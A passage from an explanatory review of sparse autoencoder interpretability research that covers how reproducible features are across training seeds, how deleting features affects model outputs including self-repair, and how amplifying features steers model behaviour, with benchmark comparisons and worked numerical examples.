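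The large ablation effects came mostly from this kind of broken cancellation. In four of the most affected models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top feature that lies outside v, which leaves the reconstruction of v unchanged. Removing that part alone caused 88% to 100% of the original damage. The ranking therefore reflects how the SAE divided up one direction more than it reflects which features the model uses.

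A penalty on the size of the activations removes most of the ambiguity. In the example, the activity of the two entries totals 20, while that of a single entry along v would total only 10. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2, the sharing rate among the top 50 features rose from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. Ordinary ReLU SAEs already have this penalty, and their top features returned 95% to 100% of the time in every model tested.

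Another solution is to subtract the first principal component from the activations, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back afterwards. In the seven models with this problem, the sharing rate among the top 50 features rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. If the SAE is already trained, the features that partly align with v can be left out of the ranking instead, which worked about as well. Leaving them out also made the top features look much less important, and on GPT-2 their average effect on the loss fell from 0.097 to 0.013.

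The problem did not occur in two Gemma models, where the component is less dominant. The GPT-2 result also depends on the type of ablation. When Delisle and Tan replaced a feature's active values with other values it normally takes, instead of with zero, 83% of the top 50 features returned even in the original SAEs.

This correction doesn't solve seed dependence in general. Features that partly align with v make up only about 1% of the dictionary, and sharing across the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68% with or without the correction. Across all features, importance and reproducibility were weakly positively correlated, which is consistent with the masking test.

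The first principal component can make reconstruction look far better than it is. The SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that component.

### Pooled and anchored dictionaries

Researchers can combine runs that disagree. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 features that reappeared most often. After brief training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. It did slightly better at probing and descriptions and slightly worse on two tests of targeted ablation. Some of its features became less reproducible during this training, so features that rarely return can still be useful for reconstruction.

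*Archetypal SAE* (2025) proposes an anchored dictionary, in which every decoder vector has to be a weighted average of data points. Runs with this constraint ended with very similar dictionaries. But Brzozowski and Chung found that the runs' decoder vectors were already identical before training, because each run took them from the same clusters of data points.

Brzozowski and Chung then gave each run its own random start on Pythia-160m. After 50 million tokens, the average similarity between a feature and its nearest match was about 0.65 for the anchored dictionaries and 0.83 for ordinary TopK ones, so the constraint made the runs agree less, at least in this setting.

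A shared random seed can make the results of other studies misleading too. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope began from the same seed. An earlier study had found good matches between Gemma Scope features in neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose think its results probably depend on the shared seed.

### Recurrence without use, and use without recurrence

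A feature can return in every run even if the model does not use it. An ordinary SAE is trained only on activations, so it will find any sufficiently prominent pattern in them each time. In the earlier example with two coordinates, h₂ would be as easy to find as h₁, although later layers use only h₁. Recurrence is still some evidence about the model, since most features from a randomly initialised GPT-2 did not return. But training may also produce recurring patterns that have little effect on the output.

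Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, found signs of this in GPT-2 small. They compared ordinary ReLU SAEs with end-to-end SAEs, which learn to preserve the model's output instead of the activation. Ordinary SAEs trained from different seeds learned similar features. But an ordinary SAE needed about 69 active features per token to preserve the output as well as an end-to-end SAE did with about 28, which suggests that much of what ordinary SAEs represent matters little to the output. Braun and colleagues also identified one direction that an ordinary SAE reconstructed faithfully despite its small effect on the model's predictions.

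A model can also use a direction that an SAE misses. On the word "short", for example, Gemma uses the "starts with S" direction, but the SAE feature for that direction does not activate. Similarly, a model may depend on a whole subspace even if each run of the analysis finds different axes within it.

End-to-end SAEs seem to provide another example, since their features affect the output by design yet differed considerably between seeds. But these SAEs also changed later layers' activations much more than ordinary SAEs did, so their features may work through routes the model does not normally use. When Braun and colleagues also trained the SAEs to keep later activations close to their usual values, different seeds again produced similar features, with about 37 active per token. Much of the disagreement between seeds therefore came from solutions that produced the right output in an unusual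 way.

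## What happens when a feature is deleted

The most direct way to test whether a model uses a feature is to delete it and see how the output changes.

### Running the model with and without a feature

Deleting SAE feature i takes five steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt up to the SAE's layer and record the activation h.
2. Encode h to find how active each feature is.
3. Set the activity of feature i, fᵢ, to zero and leave the others alone.
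4. Decode the result, which gives the usual reconstruction ĥ minus fᵢdᵢ.
5. Put this vector in the place of h, run the remaining layers and record the logits.

A fair test compares the run without feature i to a run that uses the full reconstruction ĥ. In an invented example, the logit of "Paris" is 15.0 in the untouched model, 14.2 when ĥ replaces h, and 13.9 when feature i is also deleted from ĥ. Deleting the feature therefore lowers the logit by 0.3. Comparing with the untouched model would give a drop of 1.1, but 0.8 of that comes from the SAE's reconstruction error.

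The second method is to subtract the feature's contribution from the original activation, giving h − fᵢdᵢ, as in the first section. This keeps the reconstruction error and allows a comparison with the untouched model. The two runs differ by the same vector as before, but the measured effect may differ slightly because the later layers are nonlinear and start from a different activation. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) uses the first method for single features and the second for groups.

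Running the model again for every feature is slow, so researchers often estimate the effect from gradients:

change in output ≈ −Σₜ fᵢ(hₜ) (dᵢ·gₜ)

Here hₜ is the activation at token t, and gₜ is the rate at which the output changes with each coordinate of hₜ. One backward pass gives gₜ for every token, which is enough to estimate the effect of deleting each feature. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) compared these estimates with real deletions on four models. Where a deletion had any effect, the estimate had the right sign 91% to 97% of the time.

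### What to put in the feature's place

Instead of setting a feature to zero, researchers can replace its value with its average over a set of texts (mean ablation) or its value on another text chosen at random (resample ablation). *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) introduces a third option, a constant that researchers tune to harm the model's performance as little as possible.

The choice between zero ablation and mean ablation matters a great deal for attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. All heads write to the same residual stream, so setting even an irrelevant head's output to zero can give later layers an activation unlike any they normally receive. Replacing the output with its average at least preserves the part that is the same on every input. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*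 (2024) reports that a model reduced by zero ablation needed more of its components to perform well than one reduced by mean ablation.

The choice of replacement value matters less for most SAE features, because they are normally zero. If a feature is active on 0.5% of tokens, with an average strength of 10 when active, its mean over all tokens is 0.05, and its value on a randomly chosen token is exactly zero 99.5% of the time. The choice matters more when the mean is taken over a narrow set of prompts that all activate the feature. That mean may be close to the value it replaces, and mean ablation would then remove almost nothing.

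Zeroing a feature can also do damage that has little to do with the feature's role. Delisle and Tan found that removing a single feature from GPT-2 could raise perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 17%. Most of the damage from removing such features came from breaking a cancellation between dictionary entries (see the previous section).

### Deleting features for single words

Features that stand for one word are the easiest to test, since there is little doubt about which logit to watch. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) screened 3.9 million features from public SAEs on six models. They call a feature single-token if it responds to one word and its variants, such as "sovereign", "Sovereign" and "sovereignty".

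The deletion tests used features whose decoder vector pointed much more closely towards one token's embedding than towards any other. The tests deleted each feature wherever it was active in 4,096 passages of web text and measured the change in that token's logit. For comparison, they also deleted random features of similar strength from the same SAE. Deleting the single-token features lowered the logit significantly more than deleting the random ones in 178 of 208 layers across seven combinations of model and SAE.

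Most of the drops were tiny. The median was 0.37 logits for Llama-3.1-8B but 0.002 to 0.03 for the other six combinations. A drop of 0.005 reduces a token's odds by about 0.5%, so "causally necessary" is too strong for these features. In Gemma-2-2B, the average drop was 13 to 30 times larger for deletions in the last quarter of the layers than in the first, but early deletions disrupted the layers after them much more than late ones did.

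This measurement has two weaknesses. If a feature is active on the word "sovereign", the logit at that position is for "sovereign" as the next word, which is rarely the right continuation. Most of these decoder vectors also point towards the token's column in the unembedding matrix, so subtracting one tends to lower the token's logit directly, even if no later layer uses the feature.

Cho and colleagues tested this explanation by deleting other features whose decoder vectors were as close as possible to the same embedding. The single-token features had a significantly larger effect in eight of nine tests. But close matches were scarce. In layer 1 of Llama, the comparison features also lowered the logit by 1.32 on average, compared with 1.91 for the single-token features, so much of the effect in that layer may come from the direction of the vector alone.

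### The same word in different SAEs

Cho and colleagues also argue that a feature's importance depends on the family of SAEs it comes from. With LlamaScope SAEs, the token's rank among all possible tokens was at most twice its earlier value for 96% to 98% of features. With the SAEs on Gemma 2 models, this held for only 62% to 71% of features, so more of the damage persisted. They describe the LlamaScope result as recovery and suggest that other features compensate.

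However, they computed the rank by applying the unembedding matrix to the edited activation at the same layer, before later layers could compensate for the deletion. A high figure means only that enough of the token's direction remained after the deletion. They also ran LlamaScope only on Llama and DeepSeek models, and the other families only on Gemma models and GPT-2, so differences between the models may explain the contrast. At the final output, deleting the supposedly redundant Llama features had by far the largest median effect.

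Comparisons within one model are more convincing. In layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, two SAEs each had a feature for "al", as in "et al." Deleting one feature lowered the logit by 0.38, and deleting the other lowered it by 2.72. In layer 1, quadrupling the number of active entries in TopK SAEs from 25 to 100 cut the average effect to about a quarter, from 0.152 logits to 0.036, as we would expect if the SAE divides the same information among more entries. JumpReLU SAEs did not follow this pattern. Still, the size of a deletion's effect depends on how the SAE divides up the activation as well as on what the model does with it.

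### How a model can make up for a deletion

Deleting a feature that the model uses may have little effect if other parts of the network make up for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair and have studied it mostly in attention heads. They first noticed it in GPT-2 small, on prompts like "When Tom and Mary went to the school, Tom gave a pen to". Certain heads copy the name "Mary" to the output, and when researchers deleted those heads, backup heads took over. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes the same behaviour in whole attention layers.

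*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured self-repair for individual attention heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the logit of the correct token. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5, deleting it should lower the logit by 0.5 if nothing else changes. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in later layers of many models, but its size varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the correct token's logit rose after a deletion.

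Some of this apparent repair happens without any backup component. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Deleting the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3, but the neuron was already opposing the head in the intact model. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that apparent self-repair often has this form. On the task with names, all seven heads that fitted its account were already acting as counterweights in the intact model.

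Layer normalisation can produce the same appearance. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to its length. Deleting a head usually shortens the stream, so S falls to S′ and every remaining contribution grows. For a head in the last layer, Rushing and Nanda derive

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

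If the logit is 15, S/S′ is 1.02 and the direct effect falls by 0.5, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in the stream's length offsets more than half of the loss. By a rough estimate, this rescaling offset about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Zero ablation is especially prone to this problem. For one head in Pythia-160m, zeroing shortened the stream on every token tested, while resampling shortened it on 91%.

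Real backups exist, and the way to find them is to delete components together. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested this on the eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small. Ranking heads by the effect of deleting each one alone placed a backup head above an ordinary head only 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Removing the three main heads first, then ranking the remaining heads by how much each one's effect grew, raised this to 94%.

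### Other reasons for a null result

Deletion can also understate an SAE feature's importance. Several features may share one concept, as happens with splitting and absorption, so deleting one leaves the concept largely in place. A feature may also have its effect at an earlier token. Guo and colleagues found that about 30% to 37% of the features they selected in GPT-2 and the Gemma models had an estimated effect on the answer that a probe at the final token missed. Almost all of these were never active at that token, so deleting them only there would have changed nothing.

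Accuracy can also stay high when deleting features has an effect. Munigety trained an SAE on GPT-2 small for the task with names and found features that were active when a particular name was the right answer. Deleting one of these features reduced its name's lead over the wrong name by about 0.7 logits and had almost no effect on other prompts. But when fifteen such features were deleted at once, the model still answered 98% of prompts correctly. Munigety concludes that the network has redundant pathways.

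The features may be redundant, but the experiment doesn't establish that. The correct name started with an average lead of 3.7 logits, so losing 0.7 would rarely change the answer. The ten most selective features also belonged to ten different names, so deleting all of them removed only about one relevant feature from each prompt. A better test of redundancy would delete several features for the same name.

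### Strong activity is a poor guide to importance

Researchers often choose which features to delete by how closely their activity tracks the behaviour of interest. Guo and colleagues give an example of how this can mislead. After the words "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Deleting the feature that a correlational method ranked first barely changed this probability, although it altered the activation four times as much as deleting the feature ranked 23rd. Deleting the 23rd-ranked feature raised the probability to 0.403, so that feature had been making the right answer less likely.

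They picked this example afterwards for its contrast, but their overall results agree with it. For every combination of model and task, features chosen by gradient estimates had larger average effects on new prompts than features chosen by correlation. Among ten name features, Munigety found that the more selective ones tended to matter less (r = −0.56), but with so few features, that could easily be chance.

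### Deleting the features behind a task

Hoang and colleagues provide some of the strongest evidence that models use SAE features. They studied three SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 entries, on four tasks in which the prompt itself sets the rule:

- In sequence copying, the prompt repeats a string of random words, and the model has to output the word that followed the string the first time.
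- In word labelling, the prompt assigns labels to sets of words. If "produce" and "smell" go with "find", a later list that contains both words calls for the answer "find".
- In rule completion, the categories are invented. The prompt states that every storpist is a stopin, and the model has to apply this to a new name.
- In translation, the prompt gives a few word pairs in two languages and then asks for another.

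For each task, they used only prompts that the model completed correctly, and selected the features that were active at the final token on at least 90% of those prompts. This gave between 4 and 78 features per task. They then deleted each set at that token, keeping the reconstruction error, and compared the result with deleting 20 random sets of the same size and similar activity. The table gives the accuracy after deletion, with the average for the random sets in brackets.

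| Task | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence copying | 95.7% (98.3%) | 65.1% (95.7%) | 64.3% (95.8%) |
| Word labelling | 76.5% (93.4%) | 18.4% (93.6%) | 19.9% (94.7%) |
| Rule completion | 71.3% (94.4%) | 47.1% (95.7%) | 17.9% (92.1%) |
| Translation | 89.9% (98.7%) | 72.9% (98.2%) | 66.0% (97.5%) |

In the most striking TopK result, deleting 9 of 65,000 features cut accuracy on word labelling from 100% to 18.4%, while deleting random sets of features left it at 93.6%. This is hard to explain if the selected features merely correlate with the task.

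It is less clear what the features do. They are active on nearly every prompt whatever the answer is, so some may carry a general signal, for example that an answer is due, rather than do the copying or labelling. Some of the features also recur across tasks, which fits either possibility. The random sets can't match them exactly, because every feature that met the 90% criterion had already been selected. Hoang and colleagues deleted the features together, so the results don't show that each one matters.

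### Whether one feature has one effect

Hoang and colleagues then asked whether deleting the same feature changes the output in the same way on different prompts. For each of up to 64 prompts per feature, they recorded the changes in all the logits as a vector and scaled it to length one. The average cosine similarity between these vectors measures how consistent the effect is. It is 1 if the logits always move in the same proportions and about 0 if the changes are unrelated.

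They counted a feature as having a single direction of effect if this average was at least 0.8 and one axis accounted for at least 80% of the variation. They also looked for effects that varied within a few dimensions. Besides the features from the four tasks, they used the RAVEL benchmark to select and test features that help control which country the model assigns to a city.

| Features | Number | Single direction | A few dimensions | Diffuse | No defined geometry | Other |
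|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four prompt-based tasks, all SAEs | 239 | 3 | 3 | 74 | 159 | 0 |
| City and country, ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 | 1,860 | 4,760 | 12 |
| City and country, TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 424 | 277 | 441 | 11 |
| City and country, Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 530 | 452 | 759 | 3 |

Single directions were rare for both kinds of features. The main difference was that the effects of the city features fit into a few dimensions 14% to 36% of the time, compared with about 1% for the others. Some of the 239 features are counted more than once because they were selected for several tasks.

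The test is demanding, partly because it gives all of the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary equal weight. Suppose that deleting a feature always lowers the logit of "France" by 2 and changes every other logit by a random amount of about 0.01. The random changes have a combined length of 0.01 × √256,000 ≈ 5.1, so the average cosine similarity is only

2² / (2² + 5.1²) ≈ 0.13

The feature would fail by a wide margin, although anyone interested in countries would call its effect very consistent.

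The evidence is also narrow. It comes from one layer of one model with 2 billion parameters, and more than half of the features from the prompt-based tasks and from the ReLU SAE had no defined geometry. Hoang and colleagues do not extend their conclusions to those cases. The link to factual knowledge is weak too, because the method selected 12,900 ReLU features, about a fifth of the dictionary, and so many features are unlikely to be mainly about countries.

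### Why a copying feature should have varying effects

Hoang and colleagues explain the difference between the two groups with an analogy from programming, where a variable can hold a value or a pointer to where the value is stored. A value-like feature stands for the same information in every context. A "Paris" feature, for example, might matter in the same way whether the prompt is about capitals or tourism. A pointer-like feature supports an operation, such as copying, and the prompt supplies the content.

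If a pointer-like feature is a stable causal component, deleting it should have different effects in different contexts. For example, deleting a copying feature should lower the logit of "apple" when the word to copy is "apple", and the logit of "car" when the word is "car". These two changes have a cosine similarity of 0, even though the feature has the same function both times. An SAE feature adds the same vector dᵢ to the activation in every context, so it can't supply "apple" on one prompt and "car" on another. But it could signal later layers to copy a word from elsewhere in the prompt.

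The diffuse effects don't confirm this account either, because deleting a direction with no particular role could also disturb the logits in unrelated ways. A better test would check whether deleting one feature lowers the logit of whichever word the model should copy. The drops in accuracy suggest that deleting whole sets of features has this effect, but they don't show it for individual features.

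If features are stable causal components, deleting a value-like feature should have more regular effects, and the city features do show some regularity. Even so, deleting a value-like feature may not change the logits in the same way for every prompt. Deleting a "France" feature, for example, should lower "France" when the prompt asks for a country and "French" when it asks for a language. The results do count against the stronger assumption that researchers can measure a feature's effect on the logits once and rely on it everywhere. The effects of steering also vary between prompts.

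Munigety's experiment comes closer to testing the effect on the task, because it measures the correct name's lead. Deleting a name feature reduced this lead by 0.89 logits on average with the original wording, and by 0.79 when the prompts mentioned new places and objects. When Munigety rephrased the sentence ("it was Tom who handed a pen to"), the reduction was only 0.42, although the features were almost as active as before. The effect fell from 0.92 to 0.74 for the "Mary" feature and from 0.85 to 0.08 for the "Sid" feature.

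So the features kept the same kind of effect with the new wording, but its size changed. This may be partly because Munigety trained the SAE on only 2,000 prompts, all with the original wording. The effect of the attention head that contributes most to the answer hardly changed. Transferring its output from one prompt to another restored 102% of the difference between the two prompts' answers with the original wording and 96% with the new one.

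## What happens when a feature is amplified

In steering, the reverse of deletion, researchers add a feature to an activation and check whether this is enough to produce a behaviour. In the best-known demonstration, from 2024, Anthropic researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model's responses turned to the bridge. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) cites this as a famous case of steering with an SAE feature.

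### How hard to push and what to measure

Steering changes an activation from h to h + αd, usually at every token, where α sets the strength. Some features are naturally much more active than others, so researchers often set α = s·m, where m is the feature's largest activation on a sample of texts and s is a steering factor. If a "Paris" feature's largest activation is 12, a steering factor of 2 adds 24d.

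The useful range of α can be narrow. Arad and colleagues amplified a "hair" feature on text beginning "She saw". A low factor had no effect, a moderate one produced a sentence about a girl with messy hair, and a high one produced the word "hair" over and over. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports a similar range in a model that works as an agent. In one setting, a multiplier of 1 increased how often the model acted without asking the user by 0.23 standard deviations, and a multiplier of 2 increased it by 0.80. At 3, the model took no action in 84% of runs, compared with 38% without steering.

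The right amplification strength also differs between features. According to *Look Before You Steer* (2026), how closely other decoder vectors crowd around a feature partly predicts the strength it needs, with rank correlations of up to 0.55 in absolute value.

A good test therefore has to check more than whether the concept appears. AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, introduced, uses a language model to give each response 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (C), for following the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

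score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

which is zero if any of the three is zero. For example, a model steered with an "alcohol" feature correctly translated "good evening" into French and then added a warning to drink responsibly. It got 2, 2 and 1, for an overall score of 1.5. A model steered with a "China" feature answered a question about Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing, and scored zero because it had ignored the instruction. The instruction score is only a rough check on side effects, since it would miss a change in, say, the model's politics.

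### What a successful push shows

If adding a feature's direction to a model's activations reliably produces a behaviour, the direction is sufficient for that behaviour at that strength and on those prompts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes an SAE feature that, when amplified, made a model begin its answers with refusal phrases on questions it would otherwise have got wrong. The added vector needed to be about half as long as a typical activation, while a probe direction needed a vector roughly twice as long as the SAE feature's. But only about a third of the steered answers counted as refusals under a stricter standard. Forcing the model to start with the same phrases gave about the same rate, so amplifying the feature may have done little more than supply the opening words.

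Showing that amplifying a feature is sufficient to produce a behaviour also doesn't show that the model normally produces it this way. A steering factor above 1 adds more than the feature's highest activation in the sample, which may activate a pathway that is normally inactive. Successful steering doesn't identify a unique direction either, because different vectors can have the same effect. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, found that refusal vectors from three methods pointed in quite different directions (cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42) but acted through largely the same parts of the network.

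### AxBench: good detectors can be poor handles

Wu and colleagues compared SAE steering with prompting, fine-tuning and several other kinds of steering. They took 500 concepts from the automatic labels of Gemma Scope features in two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and built 144 labelled training examples per concept. They trained the supervised methods on these examples, while the basic SAE method just used the feature each label came from. For each concept, the models answered 10 instructions at 14 steering strengths. The researchers chose the best strength on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half.

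Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects the concept in new text. The detection score is the probability that the method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (small trained additions to the weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
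| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

SAE features did worse than a simple difference of means on both tests. Wu and colleagues partly attribute this to the automatic labels, which often describe single words and miss broader concepts. The labels probably explain much of the poor detection, because choosing features with the labelled examples instead raised it from 0.695 to 0.917, but this did not improve steering. The gap between detection and steering is even larger for the probe. As in the earlier example with two coordinates, the probe may rely on parts of the activation that later layers don't use.

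### Input features and output features

Arad and colleagues explain the gap by separating input features, which mainly track the model's input text, from output features, which mainly affect the text it generates next. They normalise a feature's decoder vector and multiply it by the unembedding matrix to list the 20 tokens the feature promotes most directly. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature strongly on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure how much the probability of the highest-ranked token on the list rises, with a small adjustment for its rank.

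A feature in layer 8 for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. The "hair" feature, in layer 22, had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. In a sample of 100 features per layer from the two Gemma models, few features scored high on both. High input scores were mostly in the first half of the network, and high output scores were mostly in the last third.

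A feature with a low output score can still affect what the model writes. When Arad and colleagues strongly amplified the "primary" feature, the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". We would expect this from a causal component that represents the current word. Some features with high scores on both measures behaved similarly, such as a "contact" feature that produced the word "lenses". These features may have a consistent role in the network and still be useless for making the model write about primary schools or contacts.

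The usual way of choosing features favours input features. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), for example, selects the features whose activity differs most between texts with and without the target behaviour. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing features by such statistics alone was suboptimal across several steering methods and tasks.

### Two replies to AxBench

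Arad and colleagues reran the AxBench test on Gemma-2-9B and then dropped features with low output scores.

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, Wu and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.580 |

They describe a two- to threefold improvement over the original scores. At layer 31, however, about three quarters of that gain appeared in their rerun before they filtered any features. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain this. Within the rerun, the filter raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The filter also removes concepts along with features, while the LoRA scores still cover all 500 concepts, so the comparison with LoRA favours the SAE.

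Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic labels with topics that people had assigned. They ran posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, through Gemma-2-9B and matched each SAE feature to the tags of the posts on which it was active. They dropped rare tags, as well as features with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs. They chose a steering strength for each pair by cross-validation on 20 instructions.

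On several forums, the selected features scored about as well as the LoRA reference from AxBench but worse than prompting. The output-score filter made only a modest difference. Part of the improvement came from the choice of features, since the selected ones also beat random ones when both kept their original labels. The same approach did not steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

This comparison isn't like for like either, because the LoRA reference comes from other concepts and layers. Tags such as "baseball" are also probably easier to work into an answer, since prompting scores rose too. But Jørgensen and Hansen point out that the gap between SAE steering and prompting nearly closed on the concept score, the only one of the three that depends on the label. They also found cases where the judge was too strict, such as a "cavalry" feature that produced text about a horse and got zero for the concept.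 Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength separately for each concept, although Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used one strength for all features, so a shared strength can't explain the difference.

The studies disagree mostly because they tested different sets of features. Wu and colleagues took concepts from the SAE's list of labels and tested whether the SAE had a feature that controlled each one well. Usually it did not. The replies tested features that had already been selected, which for Jørgensen and Hansen meant 50 pairs per forum from a dictionary of about 131,000 features. Both results can be true. Some SAE features have strong effects that match their labels, but a label alone is weak evidence that a feature has such an effect.

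### Whether more interpretable SAEs steer better

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, examined the same issue for whole SAEs. They trained 90 SAEs across three language models, five SAE designs and six sparsity levels. They measured each SAE's interpretability as the average accuracy of its feature descriptions on a detection test, and its utility as its average AxBench steering score on 100 features.

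They measured the link with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares every pair of SAEs:

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked in opposite ways) / all pairs

The correlation between interpretability and steering performance was 0.298, so the more interpretable SAE of a pair was also better at steering about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active entries, and disappeared among those with 520 or more.

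Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying each one changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen-2.5-3B and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma-2-9B. The correlation between interpretability and steering score fell to −0.069, and they conclude that the link disappears among the most effective features.

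But that figure relates an SAE's interpretability to its percentage gain from selection, not to how well the selected features steer. Suppose selection raises one SAE's steering score from 0.10 to 0.30 and a more interpretable SAE's score from 0.20 to 0.50. The more interpretable SAE steers better both before and after selection, but it gains 150% while the other gains 200%. The result shows that interpretability doesn't predict which SAEs benefit most from selection. It doesn't show whether the best steering features are also easier to describe.

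### One push, several concepts

Amplifying a feature can produce the intended concept and also change others. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested this with sentences from an artificial grammar that controls four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They trained several kinds of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Most features correlated with only one concept, so they looked well separated, though each concept was spread over many features.

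For each value of a concept, such as "science", they used gradients to find the feature with the most influence on it, and set that feature to five times its highest natural activation. Probes on the last layer measured how the log-odds of every concept changed. The selectivity score is

selectivity = |change in the target| / sum of |changes in the values of other concepts|

Across SAE designs, models and training data, the average score was between 0.25 and 0.62, although the best features scored above 1. These averages look worse than they are because the denominator is a sum. If a push changes "science" by 2 and seven values of other concepts by 1 each, the score is 2/7, or 0.29, even though the target changed twice as much as anything else. Still, the side effects are substantial, and the correlational measures did not reveal them. Some of these effects may depend on the size of the push,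 because the probes were not trained on activations this far from normal.

When Mueller and colleagues steered two features together, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects (R² between 0.93 and 1.00). They call such features disjoint, meaning that they act on separate subspaces. Two perpendicular coordinates show how features can be disjoint without being selective:

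sentiment = h₁ + 0.5h₂

tense = 0.5h₁ + h₂

Raising h₁ by 1 changes sentiment by 1 and tense by 0.5. Raising h₂ by 1 changes sentiment by 0.5 and tense by 1. Raising both changes each concept by 1.5, the exact sum of the separate effects. So the coordinates don't overlap, but each one affects both concepts.

However, additive effects don't prove that the subspaces are separate, because two changes along the same direction also add up exactly in a linear system. The experiment shows more firmly that the features barely interact, so researchers could predict the effects of a combined edit, including its side effects, from the effects of the single edits.

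### When a push works backwards

The effect of steering can vary widely between prompts, even when it works on average. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) counted "anti-steerable" examples, on which steering has the opposite of its intended effect, in 40 datasets. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested difference-of-means vectors on Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering worked on average, but its effect varied in size between samples and was unreliable for many of the behaviours. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, report that vectors from every type of prompt they tried had the intended effect on average but often had the opposite effect on individual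 samples.

The first-order formula for steering suggests how amplifying a feature can sometimes reverse its usual effect. Adding a vector d with strength α changes the output by about α(d·g), where g is the gradient of the output. Because d is fixed but g changes with the prompt, the effect can be positive on average and negative in many individual cases.

Braun found that a vector is more likely to be reliable when the differences between paired training examples point in similar directions and when the examples with and without the behaviour are well separated along the vector. Vectors trained with seven types of prompt pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, which also suggests that a vector's success does not show it is the only direction that works.

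*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) identifies 15 combinations of model and concept in which a direction detects the concept well but steering along it has the opposite of the intended effect. A small change to the earlier two-coordinate example produces the same reversal. Let h₁ and h₂ both rise with the concept, and let the output be h₁ − 0.5h₂. The output is higher when the concept is present, and h₂ is a good detector of it, but raising h₂ alone lowers the output. Flipping the sign of such directions improved one steering method by up to 138%.

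Other results also show that the effect of amplification depends heavily on context. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), a personality vector steadily shifted the model's answers to a questionnaire, but had no visible effect at any strength once the prompt described an extroverted character. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) steered SAE features on multiple-choice questions at three strengths. The effect grew with each increase in strength in only 51.8% of 8,256 feature-question pairs, only slightly more often than for random active features (46.6%).

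### Following a curve instead of a straight line

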